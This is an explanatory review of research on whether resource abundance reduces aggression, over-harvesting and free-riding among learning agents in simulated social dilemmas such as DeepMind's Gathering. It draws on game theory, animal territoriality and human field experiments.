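# Does resource abundance reduce aggression among learning agents in social dilemmas?

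## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the meaning of abundance

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The standard example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. For about a decade, computer scientists have studied such dilemmas by placing learning agents in small simulated worlds, usually grids of squares with apples on them. Learning agents are programs that change their behaviour through trial and error to collect more reward. In some of these worlds, the agents learn to fight without being instructed to. In one of the first experiments, a game called Gathering, they attacked each other less when the apples grew back faster. Whether abundance reduces aggression among learning agents in general depends on how one defines abundance and aggression, and on how long one observes the agents.

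### The Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear

The simplest social dilemma has two players who each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Gathering, give this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff first:

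| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

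A game with these four payoffs is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The last condition covers the two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S). Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, stress that these terms refer to payoff differences and don't imply feelings. In the table, each difference equals 1. The game of Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has greed without fear, and the Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1) has fear without greed. When Kitts and colleagues varied greed and fear separately in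 simulated networks, the two had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived. A richer supply of resources could therefore weaken one motive without removing the other.

### From one choice to a thousand steps

In real settings such as fisheries, people make small choices, like walking forward or opening a door, and only the whole sequence amounts to cooperation or defection, as Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Matrix*. A sequential social dilemma keeps the payoff structure of a matrix game but has agents act through a sequence of such choices.

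Leibo and colleagues built their social dilemmas as Markov games, which move from state to state in steps. At each step, each agent sees part of the grid (its observation), takes an action such as stepping, turning or firing a beam, and may receive a reward, typically 1 for an apple. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps.

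An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and "cooperative" now describes a whole policy. To test whether a grid game contains a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents in conditions that produced peaceful policies and others in conditions that produced aggressive ones. They then paired the agents in every combination and averaged their earnings. These averages fill the four cells of a payoff table, and if they meet the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Aggressiveness comes in degrees, so the experimenter has to judge where to set the cut-off below which a policy counts as cooperative.

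The table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators. In a social dilemma, players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they cooperate and others defect. Fear means that defecting earns more when few others cooperate, and greed means that it earns more when many do. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games, applies the same test. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the two-player inequalities to agents with unequal payoffs.

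In Gathering, each agent has a neural network that estimates the total future reward for each available action. This total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At the default γ of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an apple now. The learning algorithm uses stored experience to move each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. Agents begin by acting at random, and the share of random actions then falls to one in ten. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself, so an agent that learns to shoot does so because, in its experience, shooting led to more apples.

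*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) defines independent learning as a family of methods in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and pursues its own return. Because the others are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. An agent's income can fall because its neighbours have improved, even if its own policy never changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the usual mathematical guarantees of convergence fail under these conditions.

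Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) take the point further in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, arguing that the more a system exploits the habits of others, the more reason it gives them to change those habits. Their position paper is about deployed AI in general, but Hertz and colleagues describe the same effect on a small scale in the apple games. Early in training, an agent has to learn to find fruit, but once every agent can do that, its main problem is how the others behave.

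### Three kinds of harm

"Defection" covers at least three sorts of behaviour, and a richer supply need not affect them alike.

Aggression is an action that harms or removes another agent. In the grid games, it usually means tagging, which is hitting a rival with a beam that removes it from play for a set number of steps. Over-harvesting is taking a renewable resource faster than it regrows, which an agent can do without attacking others. Free-riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

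Hughes and colleagues built one game for each of the last two. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, but agents are tempted to take too many. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and each agent is tempted to leave that work to others. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes common resources as rival and public goods as non-rival. An apple that one agent eats is gone for the rest, while clean water serves everyone at once.

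Experimenters often put two of these harms under one label. In the two-agent version of Harvest in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), cooperating means not stunning the other agent and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow, and it earns each agent about 0.3 per step. Defecting means stunning the other agent and stripping the apples, and it earns about 0.06. Cooperating earns about five times as much, but these figures don't separate the effect of stunning from the effect of depleting the apples.

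The distinction matters because the two can move in opposite directions. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) scored peace and sustainability separately in a twelve-agent Harvest game. Late in training the orchard recovered while tagging increased, so an experimenter who counted only surviving apples would have called the agents cooperative. Because tagged agents cannot eat, *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to restraint.

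Free-riding also needs its own measure. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Harvest and the water tiles cleaned in their version of Cleanup. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests agents run by large language models, uses an "effective number of cleaners", calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. The figure is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. It fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. One agent that got its free ride without attacking anyone wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

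### Four kinds of abundance

Resources are abundant when the supply is large relative to what all the agents together can take or need. An experimenter can create abundance in at least four ways.

The first is faster regrowth. Its effect depends on how the stock, the resource present now, relates to the flow, the new resource that appears per step. In Gathering, a picked apple returns after a fixed delay whatever the agents do, so faster regrowth always provides more apples and the agents cannot destroy the supply. In Harvest, the flow depends on the stock, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends, so faster regrowth helps only if the agents leave some apples to regrow from.

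Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, offer a usable measure of abundance for a supply of this second type. Their language-model agents share an energy reserve, and only its regrowth rate differs between the main conditions. The measure is the amount the agents need per round divided by the most the reserve can replace per round. The supply is abundant when this ratio is below 1, and demand exceeds renewal when it is above 1.

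*Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which some harvesters take at a low rate and others at a high rate. Restraint affects whether the resource collapses only when the resource's growth rate lies between those two rates. Collapse is inevitable below that range and impossible above it. An experiment that moves the growth rate from one side of that range to the other will therefore show a large effect of abundance, even if the agents are as greedy as before.

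The second way is a larger starting stock, which is hard to isolate. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained agents in a simulated fishery and varied the level at which the fish settle if left alone. They also started each run at that level, so the two always increased together. In their setting, above about 0.79 units of stock per agent, the fish survive even if every agent always fishes at full effort. At 0.5 units or less, full effort wipes them out in a single step. Even above the upper threshold, the agents may do badly, because full effort keeps the stock low and low stocks give poor catches.

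Third, there can be fewer agents per unit of supply. In the experiments of *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups of two to four agents kept a Harvest orchard healthy in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped it bare. There was no such collapse in Cleanup, where the designers had scaled apple growth to the number of agents. Danassis and colleagues' fishery experiments suggest that supply per head is not the only factor. They increased the stock in proportion to the number of agents, and larger groups still needed more fish per head before they learned to avoid depletion. Without an outside signal to coordinate by, groups of 32 and 64 avoided it only where the stock's survival was close to automatic. Even there, every agent fished at two-thirds of full effort or more, so the stock survived because it was large enough.

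The last way is to give each agent larger private reserves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) simulates a fishery in which each of five language-model agents needs seven units of catch per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and is permanently removed if they cannot cover the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise give each agent a private battery in addition to the shared reserve. Such savings affect how soon an agent becomes desperate but not how fast fish breed or energy returns, so an agent with full savings may still face a scarce common supply.

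### Reducing harm and postponing it

If agents in a richer world fight less, abundance may have either reduced aggression or postponed it. It has reduced aggression if the level stays lower once learning has settled, and postponed it if the harm still occurs later. The same distinction applies to over-harvesting and free-riding.

One reason fighting can start late is that agents need time to become skilled. Random agents aim and harvest poorly, so early peace is weak evidence that peace will last. Had Perolat and colleagues stopped at episode 800, they would have reported full orchards and declining use of the beam. Depletion began around episode 900, and fighting came later still. Deciding when learning has settled is therefore part of the experiment. Danassis and colleagues allowed training to end after 200 consecutive episodes had each reached at least 95 per cent of full length, with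 total reward varying by no more than 5 per cent. That rule is sensible for a fishery, but 200 quiet episodes would have been weak evidence in Harvest. In Gathering, by contrast, the differences in beam use appeared early and mostly persisted.

Harm can also appear only after the stock runs down. In one version of the five-agent fishery, the lake starts with a capacity of 100 fish. The stock left after each harvest doubles, up to that capacity, so a full lake can yield 50 fish a round against a demand of 35. The capacity then declines to 65, which lowers the sustainable yield to 32.5, below demand. A six-round experiment would miss this problem. Over the full twelve rounds, average supply exactly equals demand, so the community can survive if it saves during the good rounds.

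Population growth is the remaining cause. In the simulations of *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), agents grow and multiply until they fill the grid and the resource can no longer support them. When all agents shared one global resource, every run ended in total collapse, on average at time step 123. When the resource was local, 98 per cent of runs lasted to step 1,000, but the population peaked at around step 25 and had fallen to about 40 per cent of that peak by step 100. The survivors were those who restrained their own harvest and defended their property against others. Early abundance had mainly produced a larger population, which then shrank. This effect cannot appear in Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup, because the experimenter fixes the number of agents. Even where agents reproduce, a designer may limit the effect. The language-model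 simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), for example, allowed no further births once there were 60 agents.

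## When attacking a rival pays: theory, animals and people

A shot in Gathering is worth the extra apples the attacker can collect while its rival is out of the game. A small model can illustrate how that value depends on the apple supply. The model does not come from a published study.

### A threshold for attack

Suppose that apples arrive at a steady rate of λ per step and that two equally skilled agents share them. Neither agent can collect more than c apples per step, because walking takes time. While both are present, each collects min(λ/2, c), meaning half the supply or its own maximum, whichever is smaller. An agent left alone collects min(λ, c). Each step of the rival's absence is therefore worth

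g = min(λ, c) − min(λ/2, c).

A hit removes the rival for T steps, but the attacker loses k steps of its ordinary income while aiming and firing. An attack increases the attacker's total income if T × g is greater than k × min(λ/2, c).

If λ is no greater than c, a lone agent can eat the whole supply. The rival's absence is then worth λ/2 per step, which is exactly what the attacker was earning already, so an attack pays whenever T exceeds k. Between c and 2c, a lone agent can no longer keep up with the supply, and the rival's absence is worth only c − λ/2 per step. Setting the gain equal to the cost, T(c − λ/2) = kλ/2, gives a threshold:

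λ* = 2cT / (T + k).

If T exceeds k, attacking brings a net gain in apples below this supply and a net loss above it. Once λ reaches 2c, both agents are collecting as fast as they can, so neither gains anything from the other's absence.

Take c = 0.5, T = 25 and k = 5. The threshold is then 0.83 apples per step.

| Apples per step (λ) | Gain from 25 steps alone | Cost of 5 steps' income | Net gain in apples |
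|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | +5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.25 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Raising the apple supply from 0.2 to 0.5 makes attacking a rival more rewarding, because there is more to take. Extra apples reduce the net gain only once the supply exceeds what one agent can eat.

The threshold also depends on the agents' skill. If c doubles to 1, the threshold doubles to 1.67. At a supply of 1.2, the slower agents had no reason to fight. At the same supply, each of the faster agents collects 0.6 apples per step while sharing and could collect 1 alone, so an attacker now gains 10 apples and loses 3. A supply that exceeds what the agents can collect early in training may therefore fall short once they become skilled, in which case abundance only delays the fighting.

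A longer removal also raises the threshold, but never above 2c. Leibo and colleagues varied both the apple supply and the removal length in Gathering.

Three simplifications limit how far the model applies. The first is that it leaves out retaliation. At a supply of 0.5 and with c = 0.5, an attacker that is shot once in return loses 25 steps of income, or 6.25 apples, which is more than the 5 it gained. The prospect of a return shot might therefore deter an attack, but an agent that expects its rival to shoot anyway has an extra reason to shoot first.

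The model also has only two agents. In a larger group, the attacker alone bears the loss from shooting, while all the remaining agents share the benefit. If N agents divide a scarce supply equally, removing one raises each remaining agent's share from λ/N to λ/(N − 1), and the attacker gains overall only if T exceeds k(N − 1). With the values above, the attacker gains in groups of up to five and breaks even in a group of six. In a group of twelve, the removal would have to last more than 55 steps for the attacker to gain.

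Finally, apples here arrive at the same rate whatever the agents do. Where regrowth depends on how many apples are left, as in Harvest, a rival's absence can leave more apples to grow from. An attack may then increase the future supply as well as the attacker's share of it. Heavy eating can also push the supply below the threshold.

*Resource Scarcity and Conflict* (Maxwell and Reuveny, 1998) models human societies in which both the resource and the population change over time. As in the two-agent model, more efficient harvesting makes the system more vulnerable to conflict, and faster regrowth makes it less vulnerable. Conflict kills people and draws effort away from harvesting, which speeds the return to peace. It also damages the resource, and if the damage is severe enough, the whole system may collapse. Because the model assumes that low resources per person trigger conflict, its results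 describe the consequences of that link and are not evidence for it.

### Hawks, doves and the value of a prize

In the two-agent model an attacker never gets hurt. The Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury, puts the risk of injury at the centre. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and the loser of a fight between Hawks suffers an injury that costs C. A Dove shares with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. The payoffs to the row player are:

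| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose a share p of the population are Hawks. On average, a Hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. These averages are equal when p = V/C. Hawks earn more than Doves and spread when p is below this level, and they earn less when p is above it. When V is greater than C, Hawks always earn more and the Doves disappear.

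When V is below C, the payoffs rank as they do in Chicken, with greed but no fear, because retreating from a Hawk is better than fighting it. When V is above C, they rank as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear.

Abundance can raise or lower V. Adding more prizes lowers it, because an animal that retreats soon finds another. At Gathering's discount factor, an agent that gives up a contested apple for one ten steps away loses about 0.1 of an apple in discounted value. If the next apple is 100 steps away, it loses about 0.63.

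Making each prize more valuable also makes the world richer, but it has the opposite effect on fighting. With C fixed at 10, raising V from 2 to 4 doubles the share of Hawks from 20 to 40 per cent, and the share of meetings in which both sides fight rises from 4 to 16 per cent.

A simulation by Lipo and DiNapoli (2025), in *Environmental Drivers of Human Cooperation and Conflict*, offers some support for distinguishing between the two. Hawks and Doves compete on a grid where the density, clustering and regrowth rate of resources vary. In a regression over 784 runs, the share of Hawks was about 32 percentage points higher at a regrowth rate of 0.5 than at 0.1. When the proportion of squares with resources was 0.9 rather than 0.1, the share of Hawks was about 63 points lower if resources were most clustered, but about 6 points higher if they were most scattered.

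The draft is weak evidence for anything more specific. Its abstract reports that long droughts, which cut regrowth, raised the share of Hawks from 40 per cent to over 60 per cent, but in the regression, slower regrowth was associated with fewer Hawks. Lipo and DiNapoli conclude that clustering favours Doves, although their coefficients associate it with more Hawks except where resources are dense.

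### Why birds defend some flowers and not others

Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals that defend feeding territories. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the ornithologist Jerram Brown argued that a bird should defend a resource only if the benefit of exclusive use outweighs the time, energy and risk of defending it. Biologists call this idea economic defendability. Where food is very sparse, a territory large enough to live on takes too much time and energy to patrol. Where food is plentiful, the bird can eat enough without chasing others away, and the food may attract more intruders than the bird can drive off. Defence should therefore be most common at intermediate levels of supply.

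The two-agent model has an upper limit of this kind but no lower one, because an attacker loses less by attacking when it is collecting fewer apples. Suppose instead that every attack uses a fixed amount of energy, equal to f apples. Attacking is then worthwhile only when λ lies between 2f/T and 2c − 2f/T. With f = 2.5, c = 0.5 and T = 25, that range is 0.2 to 0.8 apples per step. Below the lower limit, as for an animal in a very poor habitat, the food gained by fighting doesn't make up for the energy used.

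Frank Gill and Larry Wolf worked out such a budget for a nectar-feeding bird in Kenya in *Economics of Feeding Territoriality in the Golden-winged Sunbird* (1975). In the version of their figures that textbooks use, a sunbird needs to feed for about four hours a day if each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, and 2.7 hours if each holds 3. Feeding uses 1,000 calories an hour and sitting on a perch uses 400. If keeping other birds away raises the nectar from 2 to 3 microlitres, the sunbird can sit for an extra 1.3 hours, which saves 780 calories. Chasing intruders takes about 0.28 hours a day at 3,000 calories an hour, which uses 728 calories more than sitting for the same time, so defending the flowers saves the bird only about 52 calories a day.

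Now suppose the flowers already hold 4 microlitres and defence would raise this to 6. Feeding time would fall from 2 hours to about 1.3, saving only about 400 calories, so the bird does better to let intruders feed. Similarly, in the two-agent model, an agent that is already collecting nearly as much as it can gains little by removing a rival.

Lynn Carpenter and Richard MacMillen tested for both limits in *Threshold Model of Feeding Territoriality and Test with a Hawaiian Honeycreeper* (1976). They calculated the lowest and highest levels of food production at which the ʻiʻiwi, a Hawaiian nectar-feeding bird, should hold a territory, and the birds' behaviour broadly matched the prediction.

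If aggression peaks at intermediate levels of supply, an experiment that compares only two levels may mislead. Fighting could increase as supply goes from very poor to moderate and decrease as it goes from moderate to rich, yet a comparison of the two extremes might show no difference. An experimenter needs at least three levels to detect this pattern.

### Scarcity and spite among Namibian herders

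A sunbird gets more nectar by driving off an intruder, but people sometimes harm others at a loss to themselves. A field experiment suggests that they do so more often where resources are scarce. For *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) recruited 120 people from herding communities on communal land in southern Namibia. Half lived in an area that produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half in an area that produces less than 100. Population density was almost the same in both, so people in the poorer area also had less grazing per person.

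The participants played a joy-of-destruction game. Two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars, and each decided once whether to pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. Someone interested only in their own earnings would never pay. In the low-yield area 40 per cent of the players paid, compared with 23.3 per cent in the high-yield area. The gap remained when Prediger and colleagues controlled for the size of each player's herd, so individual poverty alone does not seem to explain it.

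The same people also played a public goods game in groups of three. Each received 10 dollars and chose how much to put into a common project, and every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each member. Contributing a dollar therefore cost the giver 50 cents on balance but earned the group 1.50 dollars. Average contributions were 4.73 dollars in the low-yield area and 4.45 dollars in the high-yield area. That difference could easily be due to chance, so scarcity was associated with more destruction but not with more free-riding.

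The comparison has limits. The difference in destruction was 24 people against 14, which was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04). With only two areas, some other lasting difference between them could also explain the result. Prediger and colleagues give reasons to doubt this: differences in soil account for the difference in pasture, all the participants shared an ethnicity, a language and a religion, and nobody had moved into or out of any of the places for ten years.

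The level of destruction in the two Namibian areas is not unusual either. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies of people who harm others without a financial motive, and its supplementary tables give an average destruction rate of 29 per cent in joy-of-destruction games. One Namibian area is above that average and the other is below it.

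Fear of attack explains some of the destruction. Of the players who said, after choosing, that they expected their partner to destroy their money, 81 per cent had themselves chosen to destroy. *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) takes a similar view of a related game, as its title indicates.

But fear explains little of the gap between the two areas. The percentages that Prediger and colleagues report imply that roughly 15 people in each area expected an attack. Among those who expected no attack, 22 per cent destroyed money in the low-yield area and 7 per cent in the high-yield area. By these figures, ten more people destroyed money in the low-yield area than in the high-yield area, and people who expected no attack account for about seven of that difference. Some may have misreported what they expected, since Prediger and colleagues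 did not pay for accurate answers. If the answers were accurate, they suggest that scarcity went with a greater willingness to harm people who seemed to pose no threat, a result that a model based only on material gain cannot produce.

### Harvesting in scarcity and plenty

Experiments on harvesting from a shared resource are harder to reconcile. Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987), in *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment*, presented half of 72 subjects with a scarce remaining resource and the other half with an abundant one. Within each half, some learned that their own group had caused the scarcity or abundance, and others that the environment had. Subjects harvested more when the resource was abundant, and the difference was greater when they believed the environment was responsible.

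People may take less under scarcity and still do more harm to the resource, because a smaller harvest can be a larger share of the pool. Taking 5 units from a pool of 20 removes a quarter of it, while taking 10 from a pool of 100 removes a tenth.

Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, found the opposite pattern in Ethiopia. In their game, framed as cutting trees in a communal forest, people who faced scarcity cooperated less than those who faced abundance. Ugandan fishers in *The Effects of Growing Groups and Scarcity* did not cut back when fish became scarce or when the group grew, and a growing group with a scarce resource soon overexploited it. The fishers had not become greedier, but the resource could no longer support their usual catch.

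That result fits a model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*. In the model, self-interested users preserve a resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough, so no dilemma exists. At lower growth rates, they deplete it. In laboratory tests of the model, groups managed the resource successfully only when growing conditions were good and enough members were willing to follow a rule that left them individually worse off.

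Rules can even reverse the effect of plenty. In *Does the paradox of plenty exist?*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2025) compared groups with large and small resource pools. Groups with large pools cooperated less than those with small pools when there were no regulatory institutions, but more when there were. A result from an unregulated game may therefore not hold in a regulated one.

De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler (2018), in *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?*, argue from a laboratory experiment that people conserve a resource less when users can turn to violence once it becomes scarce. Leaving some of the resource for later is risky if a rival may seize it. On this account, the threat of a future fight leads people to over-harvest now, and the resulting scarcity makes fighting more likely.

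### Why people respond in both directions

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) review the wider literature in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* and conclude that scarcity has no single effect on how people treat each other. They propose that scarcity draws attention to whatever is missing and takes up mental capacity, so people rely more on habits, emotions and social expectations. How people then act depends partly on whether helping others would restore what they lack.

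Their clearest example comes from the COVID-19 lockdowns. People who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less in a public goods game and were less willing to give up time outside to shorten the lockdown for everyone. People who mainly missed social contact cooperated more and were more willing to make that sacrifice. Both groups lacked something, but cooperation was likely to restore only social contact.

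Most of the research in the review links scarcity to stronger favouritism towards one's own group, but seasonal studies of farmers show that the effect depends on the setting. Thai rice farmers showed less favouritism before the harvest, when food was scarcer, than after it. Afghan farmers were less likely to punish unfair behaviour in the lean season than after the harvest. Civai and colleagues suggest that in close communities, where everyone goes through the same lean months, people show leniency because they may soon need it themselves.

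However, people may punish less under scarcity because they become more sensitive to the cost of enforcing a norm, as *When resources run short* suggests. In its two experiments, people exposed to scarcity spent fewer tokens on punishing unfair offers made to others, and the effect was still present two months later. Because punishment is itself a way of harming someone, a drop in harmful acts under scarcity may mean that people have become more forgiving or only that they can no longer afford to enforce the rules.

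The agents in Gathering start without any such norms. They have no reputation to protect and no memory of past shortages, so a larger supply of apples can make them less aggressive only by changing how many they gain by shooting a rival.

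## Gathering: faster-growing apples and fewer attacks

The idea that abundance makes learning agents peaceful comes from an experiment DeepMind published in February 2017. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote in the blog post announcing it, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that agents with enough apples "learn to peacefully coexist". In the paper, Leibo and colleagues concluded more cautiously that conflict is less likely when resources are plentiful. The evidence supports the paper's conclusion better than the blog post's claim, except where apples grow back faster than an agent can eat them.

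### Two agents, one orchard and a beam

Two agents share a small grid. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1 and removes the apple, which reappears after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. If the beam hits the other agent twice, that agent is removed from the game for a fixed number of steps. The hit itself brings neither agent a reward or a penalty.

Each agent sees a coloured picture of the 15 squares ahead of it and the 10 squares to either side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. At each step it chooses among eight actions: four moves, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. Its neural network, a deep Q-network, has two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is tiny by today's standards. Each agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience. Training lasts 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

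Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to respawn, which sets how abundant they are, and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. They call this removal time the "cost of conflict," which describes its effect on the victim, but it also gives the attacker time alone with the apples.

### What a count of shots measures

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired its beam, divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. Dividing by all steps could understate the aggression of an agent that succeeds in removing its rival. For example, if an agent fires twice in 10 steps, removes its rival and then eats alone for 25 steps, it has fired on only 6 per cent of all 35 steps, but on 20 per cent of the steps when both agents were in play.

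Beam use is only a proxy for aggression, because it includes misses as well as hits. An agent with poor aim may fire more than an accurate one and do less harm.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), agents evolved in worlds where they could kill each other and eat what the dead had carried. In the largest worlds, agents with vision attacked on 1.5 per cent of steps, and agents without it attacked on 6.5 per cent. But agents with vision killed 0.73 others per attack, compared with 0.24 for those without. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 1.1 kills per 100 steps of an agent's life with vision and 1.6 without, so the agents without vision attacked more than four times as often but killed only about 1.4 times as often.

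Random actions also affect the count in Gathering. Even at the end of training, agents act at random on one step in ten, and one in eight of those random actions fires the beam. An agent that never chose to fire the beam would therefore still fire it on about 1.25 per cent of steps.

Leibo and colleagues' definition does not exclude shots fired while the rival is away. If they counted those shots, longer removals would raise the measure even if no policy changed. In a 1,000-step episode, 12 or 13 random shots come to about 1.25 per cent of the steps the agents share if both are present throughout, but 5 per cent if they are together for only 250 steps. Counting removals instead would have measured the harm more directly.

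### Scarce apples and long removals

After training, the agents were most aggressive where apples regrew slowly and a hit removed the victim for a long time, and less aggressive where apples regrew quickly or removals were short.

The paper's main text links high aggression to scarce apples or long removals, while the caption to the results links it to the two combined. Under the main text's description, a mixed case such as scarce apples with short removals would belong to both the aggressive group and the milder one. If the caption is right, scarcity alone did not make agents highly aggressive, and a designer could reduce the shooting without adding apples by returning victims to the game sooner.

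Both effects fit the threshold model of when an attack is worthwhile. Longer removal times led to more attacks, although one might expect the reverse from the Hawk–Dove game, where more severe injuries lead to fewer Hawks. A Hawk risks the injury itself, whereas in Gathering the agent that lands its shots first gets a longer monopoly and loses nothing unless its rival later hits back.

The clearest result comes from the richest settings, where apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them. Leibo and colleagues report that even the most patient agents, which were the quickest to turn aggressive in other settings, did not learn to attack there. A rival does not reduce an agent's reward if it eats only apples the agent could not have reached in time.

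This is also the best evidence that abundance can prevent aggression rather than only delay it. As agents become more skilled, they can collect apples faster than the apples grow back. But an agent moves at most one square per step, so even a perfect forager cannot collect more than one apple per step. A map with 20 apple squares and a respawn time of five steps could supply two perfect foragers and have apples left over. When the supply exceeds what perfect foragers can collect, more training cannot make apples scarce again.

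Even when apples are plentiful, a rival may get in the way. Leibo and colleagues note that the most efficient peaceful policies may need some coordination so that both agents do not head for the same apple. Removing a rival could therefore still save an agent a few wasted steps, but in the richest settings that advantage was evidently too small for the agents to learn to shoot.

### Training, patience and larger networks

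Below that level of supply, several changes made the agents more aggressive, including training. Where beam use changed during training, it almost always increased, although the early differences between settings mostly persisted.

The increase in beam use must come from what the agents have learned, because random exploration cannot explain it. Agents that act entirely at random fire on about one step in eight, and random shots become rarer as training goes on. Training ended at 40 million steps, so it is unclear whether the increase would have continued. Agents in moderately rich settings that showed little aggression at that point might have become more aggressive with further training.

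More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, also attacked more. To attack, an agent must stop collecting apples while it aims and fires, and it benefits only later, when it has the orchard to itself.

In the threshold model, with a supply of 0.5 apples per step, an attacker gives up 1.25 apples over 5 steps and then gains 6.25 over the next 25. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth about 1.2 apples at the moment of decision and the gain about 5.3, so the agent does better to attack. A less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.8 (chosen here for illustration), does better to keep eating, because the loss is worth about 0.84 apples and the gain only about 0.41.

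In Gathering, the main later effect of an attack is more apples for the attacker, so an agent that cares more about the future has more reason to attack. The victim may shoot back, but it does not remember who shot first and cannot refuse to deal with the attacker later. This result runs against the common intuition that people who care about the future behave better because they have more to lose from a damaged relationship.

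Larger networks also led to more aggression. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of attacking. An attacker has to follow a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice, while an agent collecting apples peacefully can almost ignore the rival. A small network may therefore be peaceful partly because it cannot learn to fight well.

Another experiment, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), supports this explanation. Researchers trained pairs of agents in separate runs and then swapped partners between runs. In a version of gathering without tagging, the average combined reward barely changed, from 147.3 with the original partners to 146.9 with new ones. In a laser-tag game, where an agent earned a point for hitting its rival twice, combined reward fell by between 34 and 72 per cent, depending on the map. Much of the agents'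 skill at shooting therefore depended on the habits of a particular rival.

According to the blog post by Leibo and colleagues, agents with larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity. More abundant apples reduced aggression for both network sizes but did not remove the difference between them. A supply that keeps agents with small networks fairly peaceful therefore may not do the same for more capable agents.

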